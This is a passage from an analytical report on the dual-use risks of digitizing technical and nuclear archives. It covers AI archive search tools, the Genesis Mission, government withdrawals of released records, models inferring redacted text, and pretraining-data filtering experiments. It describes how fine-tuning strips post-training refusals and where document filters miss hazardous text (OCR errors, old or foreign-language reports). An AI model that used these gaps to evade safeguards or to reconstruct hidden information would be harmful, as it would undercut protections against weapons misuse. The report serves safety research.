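Los Alamos controls access each time someone searches, whereas the decisive control at Columbia was the government's earlier choice of which records to declassify. History Lab offers the archive as a downloadable dataset on its *Data release* page and has published its chatbot's code so that other institutions can build their own. If an archive later removed a document from its website, as the Pentagon did with some reports in 2026, copies in datasets like this one would remain.

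The two cases offer limited evidence about dual-use risk because neither gives the public a good AI search tool for a large collection of released technical reports. Terrier searches technical records but is closed to the public. History Lab AI is open to the public, but it mostly contains cables, briefings and other records about policy. The cases do show that the necessary software exists and that a university team can build and run it.

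### The Genesis Mission's nuclear archive

The US government has since set out a more ambitious plan to digitize eight decades of nuclear research into a secure, searchable database. *Energy Department Announces 26 Genesis Mission Science and Technology Challenges* (2026), published on February 12, includes this plan as one of the challenges. The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, is a programme led by the Department of Energy to speed up research with AI.

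The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* describes an archive of classified experiments and weapons tests as well as unclassified nuclear science. Much of it exists only as notes, printed matter or photographs. The department wants software that reads the text, interprets images and drawings, and turns them into data that researchers can use directly in computer simulations. Staff would digitize the most valuable records first, and access controls would work across classification levels. The department expects the system to cut manual cataloguing labour by a factor of ten.

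Terrier helps a researcher find and read a report. A system that reconstructed drawings as three-dimensional models would go well beyond that, because it would also do some of the interpretation. This may be the hardest part of the plan, since the evidence for machine reading is weakest for drawings. The plan's description includes goals but no test results.

It is also unclear how much money and attention the challenge will get. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, found that the 26 challenges mostly came from existing projects at the national laboratories. A $294 million call for proposals listed 21 priority areas that only partly matched those challenges. IFP urged the Department of Energy to choose fewer priorities and set measurable outcomes. The first year's portfolio had reached 297 projects across all subjects by October 2026, according to the department's *Energy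 Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

Combining records creates a security problem that document-by-document rules do not solve. In his slides, Grisham (2026), who co-leads the Genesis data team, lists mosaic effects and data aggregation among the major challenges for the mission's wider data platform, and human versus agent access as an unresolved issue. AI agents make aggregation harder to control because they can read and compare far more documents than a person can. The data team plans to leave each laboratory in charge of its own collections and access rules, with a shared catalogue on top. This keeps decisions close to people who know the material, but rules applied to one collection at a time can still miss a sensitive combination across two.

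A central archive would be a more valuable target for theft than paper spread over many buildings. Bahrad Sokhansanj, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI who once worked at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, said in Scientific American's *Trump’s Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons* (2026) that much of the science Genesis is meant to accelerate is dual-use. Sokhansanj suggested using some of the mission's resources for cybersecurity and for countermeasures against dangerous discoveries.

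### Scientific data for open-weight models

In August 2026, the Department of Energy launched the Genesis Open Models Initiative, another part of the Genesis Mission, to produce open-weight models for science (Department of Energy, 2026). The department is developing the first model, Genesis-Science-1, with the US company Arcee AI. It asked universities, companies and laboratories to contribute scientific data for pretraining, among other things.

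On the initiative's website, the Department of Energy (2026) asks for scientific text, code, documentation and structured technical collections. A set of digitized reports could fit this description, although the call does not mention archives. Applicants first submit only a description of their material and its terms of use. Reviewers then consider scientific fit, rights and handling, the availability of experts and evaluations, and technical integration before making a final selection.

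None of these review stages is named for dual-use risk, though the "rights and handling" stage may cover it, as may the department's own review of its laboratories' material. According to Arcee AI's *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* (2026), materials from the department can enter the programme only after the department's release-review process. Neither description explains how reviewers would judge the combined effect of many individually harmless documents. The schedule was also tight, with applications for the first round of pretraining data closing on August 14 and selected contributors required to deliver by August 28.

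Review before training matters more for an open-weight model than for a search tool. Los Alamos can later change a user's permissions, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. The Department of Energy's *About Genesis-Science-1* says that open weights do not remove the need for permissions, audit logs and other controls, and that the institution using the model must enforce them. Unlike a national laboratory, someone who downloads the model to cause harm has no good reason to enforce these controls.

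The nuclear data challenge and the Open Models Initiative are separate programmes within the Genesis Mission. The planned first uses of Genesis-Science-1 are modernizing supercomputer code, analysing experiments, running simulations, materials science and energy systems. Neither the department nor Arcee says that it will be trained on the historic nuclear records. ExchangeMonitor's *Gil* (2026), a trade-press report, says that the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons will combine AI infrastructure shared within Genesis with its own research challenges, but this is not evidence that classified records will reach an open model. Terrier and History Lab AI are also separate projects. Bartman and Ham do not mention Genesis in their accounts of Terrier, and the department's description of the nuclear data challenge does not mention Terrier.

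### The case for digitizing technical archives

The strongest argument for digitizing is that some archives hold knowledge an institution cannot easily produce again. The United States now maintains its nuclear weapons without testing them, so current researchers depend on records of past tests. Most of the people who made those records have left. One of the library's managers told Snead that "today's stockpile depends upon" historical data. Paper and film also deteriorate, so an institution that waits may lose the chance to make a good copy.

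Digitizing can also make new analysis possible. Common Dreams (2017) reported on a project at Lawrence Livermore to scan films of old nuclear tests. Of an estimated 10,000 films, the laboratory had scanned 4,200, the government had declassified about 750, and 64 were on YouTube. Greg Spriggs, the physicist in charge, wanted to take measurements from the films that later scientists could use to check their simulations. He also hoped that showing the films would help dissuade people from using nuclear weapons again.

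Scanning does not recover everything experts knew. Grisham's plan for the Genesis data includes long, mainly human-written descriptions of the most important datasets, partly to record tacit information and what the research community knows about them. Los Alamos interviews specialists in addition to scanning their reports. This expensive extra work suggests that the laboratories do not expect old documents alone to be enough, even for trained readers.

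The benefits for energy research are less well documented. The Department of Energy says a searchable nuclear archive would inform future energy decisions, and its unclassified part could save researchers from repeating old experiments on materials or reactors. This is reasonable to expect, since such experiments can be slow and costly, but the department has not yet published an example from the project.

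Historians benefit from being able to ask one question across collections that used to be separate. History Lab's pilot users ranged from academic historians to high school students, few of whom could have spent weeks learning how each agency files its records. But better search cannot reach records that are still secret. According to History Lab, the average delay between an event and the release of documents about it has grown from under 10 years in 1900 to over 40 years today.

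The same limit applies to public accountability. The Department of Energy says its nuclear archive will improve transparency, but a secure database mainly helps the people allowed to use it. The public will benefit only if officials use it to find records they can release, or to answer questions they could not answer before.

Boniface (2026), in *Nuclear test veterans’ medical records were gathered by secret government lab*, reported that scientists at Porton Down, a British military research site, had collected up to 50,000 paper files that now sit in a warehouse. Veterans of Britain's nuclear tests have long complained that their medical records are missing. The government had not looked through the files, despite a two-year review of the missing records, and members of parliament were pressing the defence secretary to do so. Scanning and indexing the files could help to settle whether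 they include the veterans' records. The files contain medical information, but the index would need to be open only to investigators and the veterans concerned.

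## Records that governments published and then withdrew

Some agencies are opening their archives to AI search, while others have withdrawn records they had already released. These withdrawals are the best evidence on whether a government can make public information hard to get again. They also show what officials feared, although in several cases officials acted because a newspaper or website had made the records more visible, not because anyone had misused them.

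### Removals after September 2001

In January 2002, the New York Times reported that the US government was selling declassified documents about producing biological weapons. The government then removed many thousands of declassified documents from public access, according to *NY Times Story Leads to Shutdown of Iraqi Document Site*, an article by the Federation of American Scientists, which tracks official secrecy. Controls on unclassified information kept expanding, and in March 2002 the White House issued guidance on protecting information about weapons of mass destruction.

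The Federation thought that the removal was "probably prudent" but that the newspaper had exaggerated the documents' usefulness by calling them "cookbooks". Its article mentions no case of misuse and gives no figure for the copies already sold, which the buyers presumably kept.

The National Archives also re-examined open records that might help terrorists. In 2002, staff at the Eisenhower Presidential Library picked out a number of them, including 134 that the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) had cleared for release in 1994. FEMA then decided that two were secret in full and the other 132 in part. The Information Security Oversight Office's *Audit of the Withdrawal of Records from Public Access* (2006) points out that the rules at the time did not let an agency reclassify information it had properly released. A footnote in the printed edition, *Withdrawal of Records from Public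 Access at the National Archives* (2006), explains that the audit did not examine the wider programme for unclassified records, so its figures leave out much of the material that officials withdrew for fear of terrorism.

After the September 11 attacks, the Pentagon also took offline the reports of its Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), whose office assesses whether new weapons are ready for combat before mass production and reports to Congress every year. In the Center for Public Integrity's *Pentagon weapons test report harder to get since 9/11*, Tom Christie, who ran the office from 2001 to 2005, recalls the reasoning as "why advertise that our weapons don't work". But the public could still request a printed copy, a trade publisher sold electronic access, and two watchdog groups posted material from the reports. The removal inconvenienced casual readers, but a foreign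 government could probably have bought a subscription.

### Files withdrawn from the National Archives

Several agencies had begun a larger effort in 1999 to re-examine files on the open shelves of the National Archives. They believed that reviewers had released secrets by mistake after a 1995 presidential order sped up declassification.

The Kyl-Lott amendment, part of the defence authorization act for 1999, led the Department of Energy to search released files for two categories of nuclear information that the Atomic Energy Act protects. Restricted Data concerns the production of nuclear energy and weapons. Formerly Restricted Data concerns the military use of nuclear weapons and, despite its name, is still classified. By April 2006, the department had re-examined more than 35 million pages.

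The National Security Archive (2023), a private research group that collects declassified records, accepts that the government had accidentally released some nuclear information. It objects that Congress ordered the search without first assessing the damage, and that nobody determined which old nuclear secrets were still worth keeping. The group requested State Department records that reviewers had withdrawn between 2002 and 2004. The government reopened some of them about 20 years after their withdrawal and refused to release others. A few of the reopened records did not mention nuclear weapons. The group chose its examples to support its argument, so they show that reviewers made mistakes but not how often.

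The CIA, the Air Force and other agencies re-reviewed released records themselves, partly under secret agreements with the National Archives. In December 2005, the intelligence historian Matthew Aid noticed that dozens of documents he had copied years earlier were missing from the shelves, according to a New York Times report reprinted by the History News Network. His *Declassification in Reverse* made the programme public the following February. *Reclassification Program at National Archives Exposed*, from the Federation of American Scientists, reports that the National Security Archive posted several of the withdrawn documents online the same day. The head of the National Archives suspended the withdrawals and ordered an audit, according to the American Historical Association.

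The Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises government secrecy rules, conducted the audit. It counted at least 25,315 records withdrawn in ten re-reviews. Press reports gave a figure of 55,000 pages, but the auditors counted the paper tabs that agencies wrapped around material to be removed, and one tab could cover several documents. The count excluded nuclear information that the Department of Energy withdrew under Kyl-Lott, because a different law governs that information.

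The auditors then checked 1,353 of the records. They called a withdrawal appropriate if at least some of the text clearly met the standard for secrecy.

| Re-review | Records withdrawn | Records checked | Appropriate | Questionable | Inappropriate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force | 17,702 | 403 | 74% | 18% | 8% |
| CIA, State Department intelligence files | 3,147 | 427 | 50% | 18% | 32% |
| Kennedy Library | 816 | 251 | 98% | 2% | 0% |
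| CIA, prompted by an online collection | 254 | 138 | 78% | 9% | 13% |
| FEMA, Eisenhower Library | 134 | 134 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Across the whole sample, 64 percent of withdrawals were appropriate, 12 percent questionable and 24 percent inappropriate. These figures give small re-reviews too much weight, because the auditors checked every FEMA record but only about one in 44 from the Air Force. Weighting each re-review by the number of records it withdrew gives roughly 71 percent appropriate, 17 percent questionable and 12 percent inappropriate. This is somewhat better than the unweighted result, but the agencies still withdrew thousands of records without a clear reason.

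These percentages don't measure how dangerous the records were. The auditors marked all 134 FEMA records as inappropriate because the agency had broken the rules on reclassification, and some of those records might still have met the standard for secrecy. A record could also meet the standard without being worth hiding. The CIA withdrew many records only because an official's name, often from the 1950s, appeared in a list of people who had received a copy. Kennedy Library staff referred 612 records to other agencies in one round of checks. By the time of the audit, the agencies had decided on 269 of them and cleared 156 of those, or 58 percent, for release in full.

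The Information Security Oversight Office concluded that agencies often withdrew a record because they could keep it secret, and seldom considered whether they should. It accepted that disclosing some of the information would clearly increase the risk to national security. But it did not report any harmful use of a withdrawn record, and its auditors were not looking for that.

Withdrawal often did little to reduce access. The auditors found some of the same information in the government's own published histories and in a CIA database that visitors could search at the National Archives. One author had already turned a document from the archive into a book. When the author returned in 2005, withdrawal notices had replaced every document from the earlier visit. The Federation of American Scientists pointed out in 2006 that the book was still on sale even though the archive had withdrawn the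 original.

Legitimate readers lost access to more than the sensitive pages because agencies set aside whole boxes for checking. In April 2006, more than 932 boxes had still not been reshelved. In one collection, repeated searches destroyed the original order of the files, which historians use to work out who saw what and when.

The CIA's 2005 re-review is the closest parallel to AI search. After learning that a researcher had put a collection of declassified documents on the internet, the agency went back to the files they came from and examined about 50,000 pages. The documents had already been legally open, but nobody at the agency seems to have worried about them until they were easy to read. The CIA also withdrew 28 records that it had earlier released in response to formal requests.

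### The archive of captured Iraqi documents

In November 2006, the US government closed a public website of documents it had captured in Iraq, after The New York Times reported that some nuclear experts believed the collection included sensitive weapons design information. The problem lay in the government's own review, which had cleared the documents for release.

The Federation of American Scientists agreed that governments should protect information that could help a country build nuclear weapons, but doubted that these documents mattered as much as the newspaper suggested. It argued that the basics of weapon design had been public for decades, and that people had claimed several times since 1946 that some publication had given away the secret of the bomb. Countries were also acquiring nuclear weapons without help from the website.

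That reply is strongest against the claim that the documents were a basic guide to building a bomb. It is weaker against the narrower claim that particular details could save a skilled team some time, because general knowledge of a weapon does not include every detail. The Federation's article reports no test of either claim. It also does not report how many people had downloaded the files, so it is impossible to tell how much access the closure ended. The government suspended the whole database, including any documents of purely historical interest.

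### Inferring what a released record leaves out

These disputes were about what released documents contain, but *AI and Declassification* (Klein, 2024) raised the possibility that language models could work out what officials have removed from them. Adam Klein directs a national security centre at the University of Texas and once chaired the federal board that oversees privacy in intelligence work.

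When US agencies release a sensitive document, they usually cover the secret parts with black boxes. The surrounding sentences limit what the hidden words could be, and the width of each box shows roughly how long they are. Language models learn by predicting text from its context, which is close to the task of filling these gaps. A foreign intelligence service could train an open model further on leaked, stolen and officially released US documents. The model might then learn patterns in how officials write about certain programmes, or in what they choose to hide, that a human reader would miss.

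Klein thinks most of the guesses might be wrong, but expert analysts could discard the bad ones, and a few correct guesses would make the effort worthwhile. A model could also cover far more documents than the few analysts who specialize in the United States.

The most useful training material would be pairs of copies of the same document, one with redactions and one without. Agencies produce such pairs when they release a document twice with different redactions. The National Security Archive describes one case in which the CIA restored passages it had censored in 2012 but hid details it had published in 1992.

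Unlike aggregation, inference supplies facts that are not on any released page. A model might guess a measurement missing from a technical report, but someone would still have to check the guess. An intelligence service with its own laboratories could do that but a novice could not, so Klein's argument applies much more to states than to amateurs.

Klein did not test the idea, but government agencies could, because they hold the unredacted originals. They could give a model the public versions and count how many redacted passages it fills in correctly. Klein recommends such stress tests before release, along with congressional hearings to prepare the public for possible changes in declassification.

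Another proposal is to replace blacked-out text with short descriptions in square brackets, as two Canadian oversight bodies do. A reader might see "[specific activity]" where the original named the activity. The brackets hide the length of the missing text, but readers no longer see the original page, and the method works only for new documents. Klein suggests that, to keep the public's trust, the court or oversight body that wrote the document should also write the bracketed text, and the security agency should check only that this text is safe to release.

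Klein also considers whether governments could release much less. They could publish politically important information and withhold technical detail, or issue summaries instead of documents. Klein doubts that either would work for long, because officials would be tempted to label awkward material as technical, and few people would trust a summary. Klein calls sharply reducing transparency "deeply misguided" because intelligence agencies depend on public trust. AI can also speed up disclosure, and the State Department has used it to review more than 450,000 of its cables for release.

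### The weapons-testing reports of 2026

On July 30, 2026, the Pentagon's DOT&E removed the links to 25 years of unclassified annual reports, which had returned to its website sometime after the 2001 removal. Amy Henninger, the office's director, gave the order, according to Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*, which relays a Bloomberg story. The office moved the reports to a restricted network, so readers now need a Common Access Card, an identity card that the Pentagon issues after an FBI background check.

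Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?* reports the Pentagon's official reason, which was that adversaries could use AI and other tools to "compile disparate, unclassified data points" into detailed profiles of weaknesses in US defences and critical infrastructure. An anonymous official added that only people supporting the defence mission should have access.

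This argument is based on a real problem, since reviewers who clear one report at a time can miss what 25 of them reveal together. Software could track a weakness from year to year and combine it with contracts, budget papers and news reports. But the reports are a poor example of information that only AI can make usable. There is one a year, so a foreign military could have assigned a few analysts to read them all at any time. AI makes a bigger difference where the relevant facts are scattered over thousands of documents, and removing 25 of those documents leaves the rest available.

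Coverage of the decision includes no example of such a profile and no test showing that a model could build one. An incident monitor run by the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, lists the episode as a hazard rather than an incident because no one had reported actual harm from AI. The entry is AI-generated and does not represent the OECD's official view.

Critics saw the removal as another step in weakening the office. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered a reorganization that cut its staff by about 74 percent and its budget by nearly 80 percent, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). Authorized civilian posts fell from 126 to 30. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), by Congress's audit office, GAO, found that the remaining staff had too much work and lacked expertise in some of the programmes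 they oversaw. GAO warned of a greater risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented faults.

In a letter of August 12, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross asked Hegseth to restore the reports and explain what analysis lay behind their removal (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). They wanted answers by August 26. The law requires the office that produces the reports to give Congress an unclassified version that needs no special handling, and another law requires the Pentagon to post such reports on a public website. The letter also cites GAO's finding that the number of weapons programmes under the office's oversight had fallen by more than a third, from 265 to 173. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, gives figures of 251 and 152, which is also a drop of more than a third.

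The critics cannot prove that officials wanted to avoid embarrassment, but the office's history makes the security argument harder to accept without question. The Pentagon took the same reports offline in 2001, long before language models. The public version of the 2021 report left out performance data on more than 20 weapons programmes, according to Breaking Defense's *New Pentagon report censors details on weapons programs’ performance, flaws* (2022). In July 2026, the Pentagon also blocked the release of GAO's yearly report on the F-35 fighter, for the first time in two decades of such reports, according to POGO's *The Bunker* (2026). It did so by labelling the entire report "controlled unclassified information", a category for material that is not secret but agencies still restrict.

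On August 17, POGO found that the withdrawn reports were still on the same Pentagon website and that only the links to them were gone. Anyone who knew a file's address, or found it with a search engine, could open it. The official did not deny this when Responsible Statecraft asked. POGO posted its own copies of the annual reports and the office's lists of programmes under oversight.

It is fairly easy to check whether POGO has all the annual reports, because there should be one for each year. The office issued its oversight lists at irregular intervals, so POGO cannot be sure that it has them all. The Pentagon has therefore mostly moved access to past reports from its own site to POGO's. The effect on future reports could be much greater, because outsiders cannot copy what the office never publishes. The official did not say whether next year's report will be public.

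### Copies and the limits of recall

Other attempts to recall a document failed just as quickly. In March 2006, the Pentagon withdrew an inspector general's report that criticized information security in a missile defence system. The trade magazine Federal Computer Week reported the removal and posted the report on its own site (Aftergood 2006, *In the News*). In 2022, the State Department took down a whole volume of its official history without announcing it, according to Reader Supported News' *State Department Erases 15 Pages of Nuclear History*. The Washington Post had already reported on the records when the volume came out.

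Withdrawing records is more likely to work when they are on paper and few people have read them. Aid had copies of dozens of the documents missing from the National Archives, but agencies withdrew more than 25,000 records. Nobody knows how many of the others survive in researchers' files, so some may have become unavailable. Digitization removes this protection because one person can download an entire collection, including files nobody has opened. Any review for sensitive combinations therefore has to happen before an archive publishes its files in bulk.

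Withholding new information works better than withdrawing information already published, but officials can withhold it without showing that earlier disclosures caused damage. The Pentagon used to disclose the results of inspections of its nuclear forces, then made them secret. According to an Associated Press story carried by CBS News, the Pentagon never claimed that reporting on the results had compromised nuclear security.

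Withdrawing records can reveal what officials consider sensitive, because anyone with an older copy of a collection can compare it with the current one. In one of its re-reviews, the CIA deliberately removed harmless records as well, so that the gaps would not show which ones mattered. This made the sensitive records harder to identify but also deprived the public of more historical material.

After the 2006 audit, the agencies agreed to identify each withdrawn record as precisely as was practical and to give the reason, so that researchers could challenge the decision. But a precise notice also shows everyone else where to look for the record. The National Archives also began publishing figures on withdrawals by agency, starting with its *FY 2006 Report of Withdrawals*. These totals let the public watch for overuse of withdrawal without drawing attention to any one document.

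## Experiments that remove documents from training data

Withdrawing a report doesn't remove the copies people already hold, but a model developer can still leave it out of a pretraining corpus. In August 2025, two groups published experiments on whether this prevents a model from learning about dangerous subjects. Both trained models with and without the relevant text and found that filtering made the models less able to answer questions about those subjects while barely affecting their other abilities. However, the groups trained their filters mostly on modern scientific papers or AI-written examples, which don't resemble old scanned reports.

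### How a document filter works

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) set out to build an open-weight model that had never learned certain facts in biology. Anyone who downloads a model can train away its refusals, but it is harder to draw out knowledge the model never had. The researchers came from Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory that builds open language models. They filtered out proxy knowledge, which stands in for hazardous knowledge, and so could publish most of their methods and data. Their examples came from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a public set of multiple-choice questions. The WMDP team had also collected 24,453 papers containing the proxy knowledge and 66,360 papers on general biology.

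The first stage of the filter is a keyword list. A language model read 15,231 of the proxy papers and picked out scientific terms that seldom occur in general text, then checked each term again on its own. The team kept a term only if proxy papers accounted for at least 40 percent of its appearances in the labelled papers, which left 6,178 terms. They then ran an ordinary text search for these terms in every training document. Documents with fewer than two listed terms, 91.58 percent of the total, stayed in the corpus without further checks.

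In the second stage, a classifier reviews the documents that contain two or more terms. The classifier is a small language model that labels text instead of writing it. The team trained it on 198,184 documents, including the labelled papers, rewritten versions of them and a sample of web pages. It splits a long document into chunks and scores each one from 0 to 1. The team set the threshold at 0.0105, and the filter removes the whole document if any chunk scores above it, so even a low score can lead to removal.

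As a harmless example of how the stages work together, suppose a developer wanted a model to know nothing about marine corrosion, and the list included "pitting" and "cupronickel". A recipe that mentions pitting cherries would stay in the training data because it contains only one listed term. The 1954 corrosion report contains both terms, so it would go to the classifier. An article about old coins might also contain both, and the classifier would then have to distinguish it from the report.

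A developer can also skip the classifier and delete everything the keyword list catches. O'Brien and colleagues called this their strong filter. It removed 8.42 percent of the pretraining documents, about 34.5 million of 410 million. Their weak filter used the keyword list alone for most of training but added the classifier for a short final phase on better-selected text. In that phase, the weak filter removed 4.96 percent of the documents and the strong filter removed 9.36 percent.

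Filtering added at most 0.83 percent to the computation needed to train a model. That figure is for the version that used both stages throughout, and about half of the added computation went to writing extra examples for the classifier. Testing whether a filter works takes much more computation, because each version requires training a new model from scratch. The team did its pretraining runs under a computing contract worth $476,000.

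### What the filtered models no longer knew

The models all had 6.9 billion parameters and the same design, and each trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion were English web text, and the last 50 billion included more scientific papers and practice questions. The team replaced the removed documents with other text to keep the amount of training data the same. Any difference in knowledge should therefore come from which documents the filter removed.

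Someone without that knowledge can score 46 percent on the WMDP biology questions by always picking the longest answer, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore made two stricter tests. For the first, they dropped 405 questions that three other models could all answer from the choices alone, which left 868. For the second, they measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately, without showing it the choices together.

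| Score (%) | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter | Both stages throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy knowledge, choices shown together | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 | 35.3 |
| Proxy knowledge, answers scored separately | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 | 25.7 |
| General abilities, average of four tests | 56.1 | 55.5 | 57.9 | 57.4 |

The filtered models scored close to chance on the test that scored answers separately, but well above chance on the test that showed the choices together. On the second test, the strong filter removed 7.6 of the 18 points by which the unfiltered model beat chance. The remaining advantage could come from real knowledge or from skill at ruling out unlikely answers, which the researchers suspect explains a similar gap in another of their experiments. The filters differ by only a point or two, which could easily be noise with tests this small. Using the classifier to spare some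 documents therefore seems to have done little to weaken the filtering.

Filtering hardly changed general abilities. The strong filter lowered the score on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, by 1.7 points. The average score was higher with the weak filter, but almost all of the difference came from one test, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage, so it is not good evidence that filtering improves a model.

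Retraining the filtered models on the missing subject raised their scores, but after 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens they still scored below the unfiltered model. Safeguards that developers add after training failed after less than a tenth as much retraining. O'Brien and colleagues caution that this is not a very large amount of retraining in absolute terms, and *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) later found that actively suppressing a subject during training lasts longer than filtering alone. Filtering also did not stop the models from using relevant text supplied with the question.

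Filtering works better for some kinds of harm than others. Other researchers had removed toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to misuse. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better for precise scientific facts because models learn them from a small number of documents, whereas they can pick up a hostile tone from many kinds of text. If they are right, archival technical literature is a promising target for filtering, because a particular measurement or procedure may appear in only a few reports.

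The team also had an AI model rewrite the proxy papers with false information, then mixed the results into the last phase of training. This did not clearly improve on filtering alone, and training on the false papers often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that the papers made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better. OCR errors differ from deliberate falsehoods, but the result is a reason not to rely on garbled text to keep a model from learning a subject.

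These models were small and weaker than other open models of their size. The team stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50 percent on the original biology questions and used its remaining computing power for filtering experiments. The models could not read images and had no training in conversation. The tests covered only factual questions, so they do not show how much filtering would reduce a larger model's ability to help someone with a long practical task.

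### Anthropic's experiment

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe a similar experiment at Anthropic that covered all four CBRN subjects. A classifier scored each document for harmful content, and the team removed those that scored above a threshold. It then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on the filtered corpus and one on an unfiltered corpus with the same number of documents.

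Anthropic's headline result was a 33 percent reduction in performance on harmful questions. Accuracy fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, a drop of 2.9 percentage points. The larger figure comes from measuring performance above random guessing, which gives 25 percent on questions with four choices:

- Without filtering, the model scored 33.7 − 25 = 8.7 points above chance.
- With filtering, it scored 30.8 − 25 = 5.8 points above chance.
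- The reduction was therefore 2.9 ÷ 8.7, or about 33 percent.

This is a fair way to calculate the reduction, because a model guessing at random would still get a quarter of the answers right. But the differences in accuracy are so small that the stated margin of 0.4 points on each figure could put the reduction anywhere from 25 to 41 percent. The unfiltered model also scored only a little above chance, so the experiment is weaker evidence about how filtering would affect a model that would score far above it.

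By the same calculation, the strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed about 42 percent of the above-chance score when the model saw the answer choices together, and all of it when the model judged each answer separately. The experiments used different models, subjects and questions, so these figures do not show which filter was better. Chen and colleagues also took their questions from WMDP but do not describe removing those that a model can answer without knowing the subject, so some of the remaining 5.8 points may come from good guessing.

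At the chosen threshold, the filtered model showed no significant loss in general knowledge, science, mathematics, code or prose. Chen and colleagues found that more aggressive filtering mainly reduced performance in ordinary chemistry and biology.

### Why the best classifier did worst in training

Chen and colleagues compared six ways of detecting harmful text. The simplest searched for names on a list. The one that took the most computation used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large language model, to check each document against written rules for what counted as harmful. Another method fell between these two and used a much smaller model trained on labelled examples.

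The team had no documents already known to be harmful or harmless, so it had Claude write some to compare the classifiers. The harmless documents were answers to ordinary chemistry and biology exam questions, and the harmful ones were answers to WMDP questions. On a measure that penalizes both missed harmful documents and false alarms, the large model with written rules scored 0.96 out of 1 and the smaller trained model scored 0.94.

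Running the large model over the whole corpus would have cost too much, so the team combined it with the smaller one in a two-step filter. A model trained on text filtered this way scored slightly higher on the harmful questions than one trained on unfiltered text. The smaller classifier worked better alone, producing the 33 percent reduction.

The researchers suggest that real training documents may differ too much from the synthetic ones, or that harmful content may be hard to define in written rules and easier to learn from examples. The first explanation matters more for archives. A classifier could do well on the synthetic set just by telling two kinds of exam answer apart, but a long web page may contain only a few relevant sentences in the middle of text about something else.

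A typescript from 1954, with its page headers, tables, outdated terms and OCR errors, is even less like an exam answer written by Claude. A classifier's score on clean modern examples is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform on microfiche. Chen and colleagues also read samples of what their classifiers had flagged and judged the flags correct. That check can find false alarms but not harmful documents that a filter missed. To learn how many harmful archival documents got through, a developer would need experts to label a sample of real archival pages, including pages the filter had kept.

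### Harmless documents that filters remove

The keyword list in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98 percent of the relevant documents in a test set that included web pages, but only 44 percent of the documents it caught were relevant. That share is probably much lower in real training data, because relevant documents made up over a third of the test set and are much rarer on the web.

The team did not measure that share directly, since that would have required labeling a large sample by hand, but another of its filters allows a rough estimate. With the classifier's threshold raised from 0.0105 to 0.5, the two-stage filter removed only 0.94 percent of pretraining documents. The keyword list alone therefore removed about nine documents for each one that the classifier rated more likely than not to be relevant. O'Brien and colleagues released a model trained with this more selective filter but left it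 out of their main tests, where a good result would have been strong evidence that narrow filtering is enough.

Most of the removed documents came from a collection of scientific papers, but random samples show that the filter also removed clearly irrelevant documents. These included a news story about oil prices during the COVID-19 pandemic, an encyclopedia article about a basketball tournament cancelled because of the pandemic, and a programmer's question about protecting software from copying. Both the keyword list and the classifier had flagged all three.

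Long documents are especially likely to trigger false alarms because the two-term rule applies regardless of length. An eighty-page report is much more likely to mention two listed terms than a short web page is, and a published sample of the list includes words as common as "bioinformatics". The classifier has the same weakness, since one suspicious chunk is enough to remove the whole document. Anthropic's search for names avoided this problem by measuring how densely the names occurred in a document.

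Better keywords may not solve the problem. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) argues that hazardous and harmless knowledge share so much vocabulary that keywords cannot separate them, and proposes labelling hazardous sentences in the training data instead of deleting them. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) also describes dual-use text as hard to filter correctly. Its method removes individual tokens and keeps the rest of the document.

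### Foreign, old and badly scanned text

O'Brien and colleagues trained their classifier only on English text. They suspect this explains some strange removals, such as a set of English-to-French translation exercises that included a sentence about monitoring droughts. Filters built this way could also miss relevant documents in other languages. A list of English terms would catch a German or Russian report only if the report used the same technical names. This mattered less in their experiment, where the main corpus was English, than it would for a developer training on text in many languages.

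Older documents pose a similar problem. The keywords came from papers in PubMed, a database of biomedical research, and include the names of modern laboratory kits, databases and methods. A report from the 1950s could discuss the same subject without using any of those terms. The researchers had a language model rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles to make their classifier's examples more varied, but all of these were clean modern prose.

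Neither O'Brien and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues describe testing their filters on OCR text. The earlier calculation for keyword searches gives a rough idea of how the keyword stage would perform. It again assumes independent errors and ten-letter terms, each appearing once in the document. The table shows the chance that at least two terms survive intact, the minimum needed for the filter to flag the document.

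| Characters read correctly | Document with two listed terms | Five listed terms | Ten listed terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 91% | 99.8% |
| 98% | 67% | 99.5% | over 99.9% |
| 99.5% | 90% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Even poor OCR would rarely hide a report devoted to the target subject if the report used the listed terms. A report that covered the subject on only one page could easily slip through, because poor OCR on that page might garble all the relevant lines. The effect on the classifier is harder to predict, because garbled words could raise or lower its score.

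Text that is too damaged for a filter to recognize may also be too damaged for a model to learn much from, but the talkie experiments showed that simple cleaning recovers much of its training value. If a developer filters first and cleans later, documents that the filter missed because of their errors become readable after the last check. It would be safer to filter after cleaning, and to filter again whenever better OCR produces a new transcription. A filter might also remove a clean copy of a report but keep a garbled duplicate, which later cleaning could make readable.

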